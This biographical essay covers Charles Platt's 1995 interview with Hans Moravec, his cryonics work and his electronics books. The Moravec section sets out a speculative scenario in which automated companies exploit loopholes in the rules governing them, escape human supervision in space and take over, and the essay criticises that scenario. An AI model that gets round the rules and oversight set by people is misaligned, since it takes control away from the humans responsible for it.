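Later that year, Platt heard a much more detailed forecast in Pittsburgh from Moravec, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. In *Superhumanism* (October 1995), Platt describes typing on a laptop while Moravec took about an hour to set out the whole future, fluently and with obvious pleasure.

Moravec had spent most of the 1970s teaching a robot to cross a room, and by 1979 he had one that reached its goal three times out of four but took five hours to travel 90 feet. Robots of the mid-1990s found their way by markers on walls and floors, and could fail badly if they missed one, as when a hospital robot carrying linen fell down a flight of stairs. Moravec wanted a robot that would build its own three-dimensional map from camera images, dividing its surroundings into about a million cells and updating them once a second. He estimated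 that this would take 500 million instructions per second, when a good PC could run 200 million. He expected such robots to be cleaning buildings and making deliveries soon after 2000.

Four generations of "universal" robots would follow. The first, around 2010, would have an arm and take different programs as a games console takes cartridges, so that one machine could change a car's oil and then guard the house. The second, by 2020, would learn by trying several ways of doing a job and keeping statistics on which worked. Separate programs would send it reward and punishment signals that gradually shaped its character. The third, by 2030, would have a model of the world in which it could rehearse a task before attempting it. The fourth would be more intelligent, and by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people.

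Platt identified the model of the world as the hardest part. People know without thinking that they need a raincoat in wet weather or that a bottle is empty, but somebody has to give a machine each such fact or enable it to work the fact out. In the scheme Platt describes, robots would share this work, and once one had learned something, it could send the knowledge to all the others like any other program.

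The model would also cover feelings. A robot might record that its owner would be angry if it broke a vase, and say that it did not like bumping into things. Moravec thought that if such a robot claimed to be conscious and seemed conscious, nobody could prove that it was not. This is close to Turing's reasoning, and it shifts the burden of proof without settling the question, because failing to show that a machine lacks consciousness is not evidence that it is conscious.

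Platt asked whether Moravec was expecting too much progress in a few decades. Moravec admitted that in the 1970s he had expected human equivalence by the mid-1980s, and that around 1978 he had put it another twenty years away. He had since gathered 100 data points on the growth of computing power and estimated how much of it a robot would need by comparing the human retina with computer vision. His 1988 forecast of 2010 fell between those early guesses and the date he gave Platt. The events he forecast were not identical, but each new date was later than the last by more than the number of years between the forecasts. Vinge had quoted Platt's private remark about AI enthusiasts two years earlier, but Platt did not repeat it here.

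### Companies without people

Moravec expected whole companies to become automatic, first the assembly line, then bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management. Platt himself argued that this was less radical than it sounded, because many jobs consist of tasks that need little humanness. He wrote that decisions in law or mechanical design follow logically from facts, so a machine should be able to make them if the facts "are completely spelled out". That condition is very hard to meet, since he had just described spelling out everyday facts as the hardest problem in the field.

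If robots did all the work, nobody would earn money to buy what they made. Moravec proposed to tax the companies and pay everyone a lifelong pension starting at birth. Platt objected that Moravec was relying on the companies to obey laws that people had programmed into them, but the same programs would make the companies compete. Platt asked whether they would look for loopholes, as businesses do now, and cheat on their taxes.

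Moravec conceded that a malfunction might produce a "rogue corporation". Law-abiding companies would then have to suppress it, economically or by force, and antitrust clauses would break up any company that grew dangerously large. Platt replied that this was a second set of rules to deal with robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed "fundamentally unstable". "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws controlling them, and he called this task the most important thing humanity would ever do.

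Moravec acknowledged the problem in his reply but didn't solve it. Platt had argued that the drive to compete gives the machines a reason to get round any rule, including the rules about enforcement. Moravec offered only the hope that the best minds of the century would draft the rules well, and in the next stage of his own forecast the controls fail.

### The end of humanity in its present form

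In Moravec's scenario, companies under pressure to cut costs would move some of their work into space, because robots do not need air, the asteroid belt has minerals, and there are no pollution or safety regulations there. A small "seed colony" could build everything it needed, including copies of itself. At first the parent companies, and through them people, would remain in charge. Then one of these companies would go out of business and leave its research division running without supervision, so people would lose control without any robot rebelling. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

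These machines would compete for matter and sunlight until they had used up everything nearby. Intelligence would be the most useful trait, so they would keep shrinking and use the material they saved to build better brains. Fighting would be rare, because it would waste energy and a third party could consume the remains. Eventually a glowing region of pure computation would spread towards Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, but he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

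Moravec also expected the machines to recreate us. They would be curious about their ancestors, as we are about the origin of life, and with their computing power they could trace events backwards and simulate human civilisation down to the atom. Because they might do this many times, and the original world exists at most once, he concluded that we are probably already living in a simulation. Platt summed this up by saying that the human race is almost certainly extinct and the world is an advanced version of the computer game SimCity.

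The weakest part of Moravec's story is the machines' affection for us. Platt wrote that the idea had "some logical foundation", because the machines would grow out of our programming as a child grows from its parents' DNA, and so should keep many of our values. But the machines' descendants in the story have been through a long, unsupervised competition that rewards intelligence and efficiency, not fondness for human beings. Platt did not press Moravec on this.

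Elon University includes the article in a database of predictions, which lists Moravec as predicting that robots will "render us extinct in our present form". The wording is Platt's, and the database correctly marks it as a paraphrase. When Platt spoke of "our demise" in the interview, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would continue humanity, and would no more mean its extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents.

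### Consent and motive

Platt quotes critics who were much harsher than he was. Joseph Weizenbaum, the author of ELIZA, considered Moravec's book *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific", and the reviewer Poovan Murugesan accused him of "irresponsible optimism". Vernor Vinge said that Moravec put other technological optimists to shame, but quickly added that he meant it as praise. Other sceptics feared mass unemployment and a loss of purpose long before any machine reached the asteroids. Moravec agreed that this would happen and thought it had already begun. He put unemployment in Europe at around 15% and said that it would essentially never fall again. By the early 2020s, the rate in the European Union was below 7%.

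Platt asked about the rights of people who did not want this kind of progress. Moravec said that people like him had as much influence as mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Then, a little impatiently, he said that the others would "get used to it". He added that the market would leave them free to choose whether to buy a cleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learned, and later to one that talked like a friend.

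Moravec's two answers are hard to reconcile. If progress is a boulder that nobody can steer, it hardly matters that each purchase is voluntary. Choosing a robot for housework is also not consent to what happens in the asteroid belt, which would affect people who had never bought a robot. Platt came close to saying this when he answered that people would like the machines "until the machines cut loose".

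Platt's last doubt was about which had come first, Moravec's wish to become more than human or "his proof that it's really a very good idea". Moravec had loved machines since he was four, when he and his father built a dancing man from a construction set. When asked why he felt so much more strongly about transcendence than other scientists did, Moravec suggested that his mother had loved him well, or that his endorphins were badly adjusted. Platt guessed that Moravec was a very intelligent man who found the everyday world boring.

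If Moravec wanted his conclusion before he argued for it, that is a reason to check the steps that lead to it, such as the machines' decision to resurrect us, though it does not make the argument wrong. The same concern applies to Platt, given his novel *The Silicon Man* and his post at CryoCare. The author's note to "Superhumanism" mentions the novel but not cryonics. Even so, Platt argued at nearly every stage with Moravec, whose hopes were close to his own, and then gave Moravec the last word. He had not argued with Rudy Rucker in this way.

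## Hands-on work in cryonics and electronics

Platt says his opposition to death began at the funeral of a great-aunt when he was about twelve. She had told him about riding elephants in colonial Africa, and he was angry that the adults around him were resigned to losing her. He found a way to act on that anger in 1988, when he was 43. Platt (2019) recalls in *My Background in Cryonics* that Gregory Benford telephoned him after visiting the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, a cryonics organisation in Riverside, California, and said he thought its people might be "on to something".

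### One in 10,000

Platt was sceptical, but he persuaded *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* to take an article and visited Alcor. Michael Darwin, then its president, showed him round and answered all his questions. Platt found no flaw in the logic. He concluded that if engineers one day built machines small enough to repair individual cells, they could revive a person preserved under ideal conditions.

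He then considered how a real case might differ from an ideal one. The biological and engineering problems might prove too hard. The organisation might go bankrupt or fall into hostile hands, its equipment might fail, or a war or an economic collapse might destroy it. Legislators might ban cryonics or make it too expensive. And he might die alone and lie undiscovered until his brain had decayed. Given these risks, he guessed that a patient had about 1 chance in 10,000 of being revived.

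He gave no figure for any single risk, so nobody can check the calculation. But small odds like these are easy to reach because every hurdle has to be cleared. Ten independent hurdles, each with a 40% chance of success, would give almost exactly the same odds.

Some of the dangers on his list had already happened. According to Best's *A History of Cryonics*, cryonicists preserved 17 people between 1967 and 1973, and only one is still in liquid nitrogen. In 1979 journalists entered a vault in a cemetery at Chatsworth, California, and found nine neglected, badly decomposed bodies. In January 1988 coroner's deputies and a SWAT team raided Alcor. The coroner had found a barbiturate in the body of Dora Kent, a patient, and suspected homicide. Alcor had given her the drug after legal death and then restarted her circulation, which spread it through her body. Alcor later sued over the arrests and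 seizures and won.

Platt thought the odds unattractive but preferred them to none. He sent Alcor $20 for an associate membership and later bought life insurance to pay for his preservation.

### Giving away a freezing

Platt set out to find more members for Alcor because a member who wants to be revived needs the organisation to survive. In 1991 he wrote a one-page column for the science magazine *Omni* about his decision to sign up, with Alcor's telephone number at the bottom. Alcor told him that the column had brought in more enquiries than any other publicity. He doubted that a second testimonial would do as well, so he proposed a contest with a free cryopreservation as the prize. *Omni* agreed as long as it did not have to pay for the prize, and Alcor agreed in return for free full-page advertisements.

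Platt's article for Omni (1993) announced a prize worth over $100,000 and answered common questions about cryonics. He admitted that nobody could be certain it would work, and that no animal had been revived from the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Elsewhere he was more promotional. He called it "virtually certain" that freezing preserved the links and chemicals in which the brain stores memories, and told religious readers that cryonics was a hedge in case there was no afterlife. On overpopulation, he suggested that people might one day live in computers, as they do in *The Silicon Man*. He did not mention his own estimate of 1 in 10,000.

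*Omni*'s publicity department estimated that news of the contest reached about 30 million people. Entrants only had to write a page on why they wanted to be preserved. Just over 300 people did, or about 1 in 100,000. Platt concluded that most people did not want cryonics even as a gift.

The result is discouraging for cryonics, though less clear than Platt made it seem. The 30 million included everyone who might have heard an interview on talk radio. *Omni* sold nearly a million copies, and if all the entrants were buyers of the magazine, the rate was about 1 in 3,000. Platt was also offering only a chance of a gift, which he thought would probably fail. With 300 rivals, an entrant had roughly one chance in three million of winning the prize and then being revived. Entrants could not have known that figure, but someone could like the idea of cryonics and still not think the contest worth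 entering.

Around this time Platt explained cryonics over lunch to the science-fiction writer Barry Malzberg, who became too agitated to finish his sandwich. Malzberg compared him to a company selling tickets for a rocket to Mars when it did not know the way, could not build the rocket, knew nobody who could, and was hoping that someone in the future would work it out.

Platt thinks this was "basically correct". He answered that defeating death mattered enough to justify some risk, provided that the organisations were completely open about what they did. That is a reasonable defence of a customer who knows the odds and buys a ticket anyway, but it is harder to apply to the *Omni* article, which disclosed the missing rocket but not its author's view of the chances.

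The winner was James Baglivo, aged 22, whose essay appeared in Alcor's magazine, Cryonics (1994). Alcor bought him a $120,000 life-insurance policy. He then answered none of its messages for ten years, according to Alcor's *A-1624, James Baglivo, Patient 140*. On 25 August 2015, a nurse in New Jersey noticed an Alcor bracelet on Baglivo, who had died of cardiac arrest at 44.

The nurse called about two hours after doctors had pronounced him dead. Gaspar (2017), in *Alcor A-1624 James Baglivo Case Report*, describes what followed. Alcor had to persuade the medical examiner not to perform an autopsy, find a willing mortuary within about 90 minutes and charter an air ambulance from Arizona. Its two-man team reached him nearly twenty hours after his death. They had no time to bring his whole body to Alcor for treatment, so they preserved his head. His doctors had believed that lack of oxygen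 had already damaged his brain before he died. The one person Platt gave a free chance at revival thus faced several of the hazards that had made Platt's estimate so low.

### From CryoCare to Florida

Saul Kent, Dora Kent's son and a longtime promoter of cryonics, had concluded that publicity was a waste of effort. He told Platt in 1993 that people would take an interest once the procedures were good enough to look plausible. Kent put large sums into research. Platt didn't have that kind of money, but he had free time and began helping with cryonics cases.

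That year about 50 members left Alcor to form CryoCare, largely to keep the services of Darwin, who had left Alcor in 1992. Platt was vice-president for three years, including when he chose cryonics as his topic in the Loebner contest, and later became president. CryoCare hired Darwin's company to treat patients and Paul Wakfer's to store them. Best, who became CryoCare's president in 1999, writes that Darwin and Wakfer fell out. Darwin stopped providing his services that year, and CryoCare could not last long without him.

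When his work for *Wired* ended in 2001, Platt was living in northern Arizona, within reach of Alcor's new location in Scottsdale. He rejoined Alcor and took photographs in its operating room. He offered to update its brochures, but the chief executive, Jerry Lemler, wanted him to lead the teams that attend dying members. Platt protested that he had no qualifications, but Lemler replied that Alcor had nobody else.

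Platt ran five cases in six months. He reported one of them the next day in *The Cryopreservation of Alcor Member A-1034* (Platt, 2002). The member's heart had stopped during a physiotherapy session in California. Platt spoke to the nurses by telephone, and they agreed to inject an anti-clotting drug, compress the chest and pack the head in ice while he sent a local volunteer with more drugs. He also bought a new vehicle, rebuilt the volunteer network and organised a five-day training session for more than thirty people, the largest Alcor had held. By the end he was exhausted and kept falling ill.

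Kent suggested an easier task, looking over Suspended Animation, a company in Boca Raton, Florida, that did only standby and transport work. The Life Extension Foundation, which Kent had helped to build on sales of vitamins and supplements, had given it slightly more than $2 million. Platt found it close to collapse. The city would not grant permits, the company had no legal right to occupy its own building, and animal-rights activists were campaigning against it because its business plan had one sentence about research on rodents. Platt became general manager and sent for Aschwin de Wolf, whom he had met at the training session. After a couple of days there, de Wolf said the situation was much worse than he had expected, so he would have to get involved. Over two years they moved the company to Boynton Beach, obtained its permits and spent $200,000 on the building.

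### What a standby team does

A standby team waits near a dying member so that cooling can start as soon as a doctor or nurse declares death. The law does not let the team begin earlier. De Wolf and Platt (2023), in *Protocol*, set out the ideal sequence that Alcor aims for:

1. At least four people wait with their equipment, working in pairs on twelve-hour shifts.
2. After the declaration of death they lift the patient into a portable bath of ice and water, with a pump to keep the water moving over the skin.
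3. A machine compresses the chest. The team does not intend to revive the patient. The compressions carry oxygen to the brain, spread the drugs and bring warm blood to the surface, where it cools.
4. The team injects drugs against clotting and brain damage, and an anaesthetic in case the compressions restore some awareness.
5. If the patient is far from Alcor, the team replaces the blood with a solution used to preserve organs, usually at a mortuary, and then transports the patient.
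6. At Alcor, surgeons pump in a cryoprotectant, a chemical mixture that partly replaces the water in the cells, so that the tissue hardens like glass with little or no ice. This is called vitrification. Staff then cool the patient slowly to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, −196°C.

Until the last step, Alcor tries to keep the brain alive by present-day medical standards. Nobody can do that below freezing, because the cryoprotectant is toxic and the cold cracks tissue. Below that temperature, Alcor tries only to keep the brain's fine structure intact.

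Real cases rarely follow the sequence. Platt, who had taken part in 21 cases and coordinated six, drafted a chapter on this. *Deployment Issues* (De Wolf and Platt, 2019) lists more than two dozen problems they have seen. Members let their insurance lapse or change their minds. Relatives are hostile, the ice bath does not fit through the door, a national holiday makes it impossible to rent a van, and the ice melts during a wait of several days. The chapter recommends a coordinator who stays at headquarters, as Mission Control did for the Moon landings, because people working on a patient cannot also look up airline timetables.

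Like many of the people doing this work, Platt had no medical qualification, but he tried to recruit people who did. In February 2003, Platt (2003) announced in *Service Update* that Alcor had chosen Larry Johnson, a certified paramedic, from more than twenty applicants with medical backgrounds. According to Alcor News (2003), the instructors at that year's training session included another paramedic, a surgical technician with twenty years' experience and a mortician who had once run heart-lung machines. Johnson later secretly recorded conversations at Alcor and gave *Sports Illustrated* material for an exposé about its preservation of the baseball player Ted Williams.

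A former employee of Suspended Animation, who had worked in clinical perfusion (running the machines that circulate blood during heart surgery), later attacked the whole practice in an online debate. The critic argued that hospitals had known for decades how to connect a patient to a pump, and that cryonics companies were paying amateurs good salaries to reinvent the procedure. The critic also objected to case reports that called laypeople "surgeons" and to the company's habit of building equipment it could have bought.

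Brian Wowk, a cryobiologist and Alcor director, replied that no doctors were waiting to do the amateurs' work. Cryonics organisations did contract with surgeons and perfusionists, but cases came without warning, anywhere in the country, and sometimes kept a team at a bedside for weeks. He conceded that cryonicists tended to underestimate how hard it is to build things. Wowk explains convincingly why amateurs do the work, but he does less to answer the complaint about labels. The labels could be corrected at no cost, and they are a matter of honesty with customers, which is important by the standard Platt had set in his reply to Malzberg.

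### Cooling a body through its lungs

Platt's main piece of engineering was a machine to speed up the first stage of cooling. An ice bath works slowly because it cools from the outside. *Liquid Ventilation* (de Wolf and Platt, 2019) reproduces one human case in which the patient lost only about 0.06°C a minute in ice. Pumping the blood through a cooling circuit outside the body raised the rate to about 1.3°C a minute, but a team may need two or three hours to move the patient, set up the circuit and open the blood vessels.

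Liquid ventilation uses the lungs instead, whose inner surface covers about 160 square metres. The team only has to put a tube down the windpipe. The machine chills a perfluorocarbon, an inert liquid that can carry oxygen and carbon dioxide, to about 0°C. It pumps roughly 100 millilitres into the lungs in two seconds while an operator squeezes in oxygen from a bag, then sucks the liquid out and chills it again. Blood cools as it passes through the lungs and then flows back to the brain. The method depends on circulation, so if the patient's heart has stopped, somebody has to keep compressing the chest.

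Others had the idea before Platt. Mice and cats had survived breathing such liquids in the 1960s, and from 1996 Darwin and the physician Steve Harris had developed a chilled version for cooling. But their apparatus was too bulky to carry to a bedside, and two engineering firms failed to produce a satisfactory portable one. In 2006 Platt and a colleague, Gary Battiato, made a much simpler machine from a rugged plastic travelling case, cheap boat pumps and a tank of perfluorocarbon standing in ice water. The ice chilled and insulated the tank, and the operator could top up the ice anywhere that sold it.

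Platt's second prototype cooled animals at a peak of about 1°C a minute. He moved to California to build the third, in a workshop where he could design a part in the morning and have it made in stainless steel by evening. He set this prototype on the rails of the ice bath, above the patient's legs, but found that the height greatly weakened the suction. The fourth, begun in 2009 after he had returned to Arizona, was supposed to run largely by itself. He had so much trouble with its electronics that he handed it back to Suspended Animation in 2010. He finished a fifth, with far simpler controls, in May 2011, and laboratory staff were still using it eight years later.

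The researchers reproduced the peak cooling rate over eight years of animal tests, and almost all the animals they meant to keep alive recovered without lasting injury. But the advantage over ice is smaller than one would expect from the peak rate, because cooling slows as the body approaches the temperature of the liquid. De Wolf and Platt compared later stages of cooling and estimated that the machine cooled about six times as fast as an ice bath, though they were comparing dogs with one human being. Most of the animals also had beating hearts. When the researchers did stop the heart, the shape of a dog's chest made mechanical compressions impractical, so these tests revealed little about the situation Platt had designed the machine for. By 2019 no cryonics team had used it on a patient.

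### Why he stopped

In 2010 Platt decided that he had failed to raise the chance of revival above 1 in 10,000. He calls this a subjective judgement, and the original figure was itself a guess. He reached this view because the standby capability he had restored at Alcor was already deteriorating and several of his best volunteers had drifted away. The work was also expensive and stressful, and people who did it wore themselves out and left, taking their skills with them.

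He also thought that people working in cryonics miss the encouragement of seeing a patient recover, which keeps people going in ordinary medicine. A patient who was reached at once and cooled quickly is stored in liquid nitrogen just like one who lay for hours without help, and nobody can easily tell them apart. Brain scans now show which areas are free of ice, but not whether those areas could work again. Platt expects no one will know for perhaps a hundred years. This harms the work as well as morale, because a team that never learns how its patients fared can't tell which of its habits matter.

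The best recent evidence comes from laboratory work first reported in 2025. Alexander German and colleagues vitrified slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for memory, and found that after rewarming, the nerve cells could again signal and strengthen their connections. The tissue was fresh and came from healthy animals, so the result shows that delicate brain structure can survive vitrification, but it doesn't show how much survives in a person whose circulation stopped hours before treatment.

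To keep the skills from disappearing, Platt also worked with de Wolf on a reference work for Alcor, *Human Cryopreservation Procedures* (de Wolf and Platt, 2020), which they present as a remedy for "institutional amnesia". Only a handful of people had the necessary knowledge, and much of it had never been written down. De Wolf, who had taught himself the biochemistry, drafted eleven of the twenty sections. Platt drafted eight, including those on law, cooling, transport and long-term storage, and drew the diagrams. He still believes that Kent was right about improving procedures until their merit is obvious, though he does not expect to live to see that happen.

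### Learning by breaking things

Platt's careers in cryonics and electronics overlapped, although he writes that he went back to his primary occupation and started writing books about electronics in 2010. He became a section editor of *Make*, a magazine for people who build things at home, in 2007, while still working full time on liquid ventilation. O'Reilly Media published his *Make: Electronics* in December 2009, while he was having trouble with the fourth prototype.

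Platt's interest in electronics dated back to at least age fifteen, when he built a telephone answering machine from a tape recorder and military-surplus relays. His cooling machines drew on the same kind of knowledge. A single 555 timer, a cheap chip that can switch a device on and off at set intervals, controlled the first one. *Make: Electronics* teaches beginners to use the same chip.

The book, subtitled *Learning by Discovery*, introduces theory only after something has happened that needs explaining. In an early experiment, Platt has the reader short-circuit a battery, which most manuals forbid. The reader joins the two ends of an ordinary AA alkaline cell with a wire and feels it grow hot, then puts a small fuse in the circuit and watches the metal inside it melt. Platt then explains that current equals voltage divided by resistance, so 1.5 volts across a 1,500-ohm resistor drives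 only a thousandth of an amp. A plain wire has almost no resistance, so the current rises to the most that the battery can supply.

The method suits electronics because the parts are cheap and mistakes are obvious immediately, but the author must choose the mistakes carefully. An AA cell is safe to abuse in this way, but a rechargeable battery can deliver far more current, so Platt warns readers not to use one. A beginner who blows a fuse sees the result within seconds, which is feedback Platt never got from a cryonics case.

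Platt describes one of his electronics books as very successful, evidently *Make: Electronics*, which went into a second edition in 2015 and a third in 2021. He took the photographs and drew the illustrations, and readers could buy kits of the components. *Make* named him a contributing editor in 2011. *Make: More Electronics* (2014) continued the course, *Make: Tools* (2016) applied the same approach to hand tools, and *Easy Electronics* (2017) was a shorter introduction for readers without tools.

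The three volumes of his *Encyclopedia of Electronic Components* (2012 to 2016) are for people who already know what they want to build. Platt arranged the components by function, so a reader who needs to switch a current or detect movement can compare the parts that would do it. The first volume mainly covers power and basic components such as resistors and relays, the second covers signals, light and sound, and the third covers sensors.
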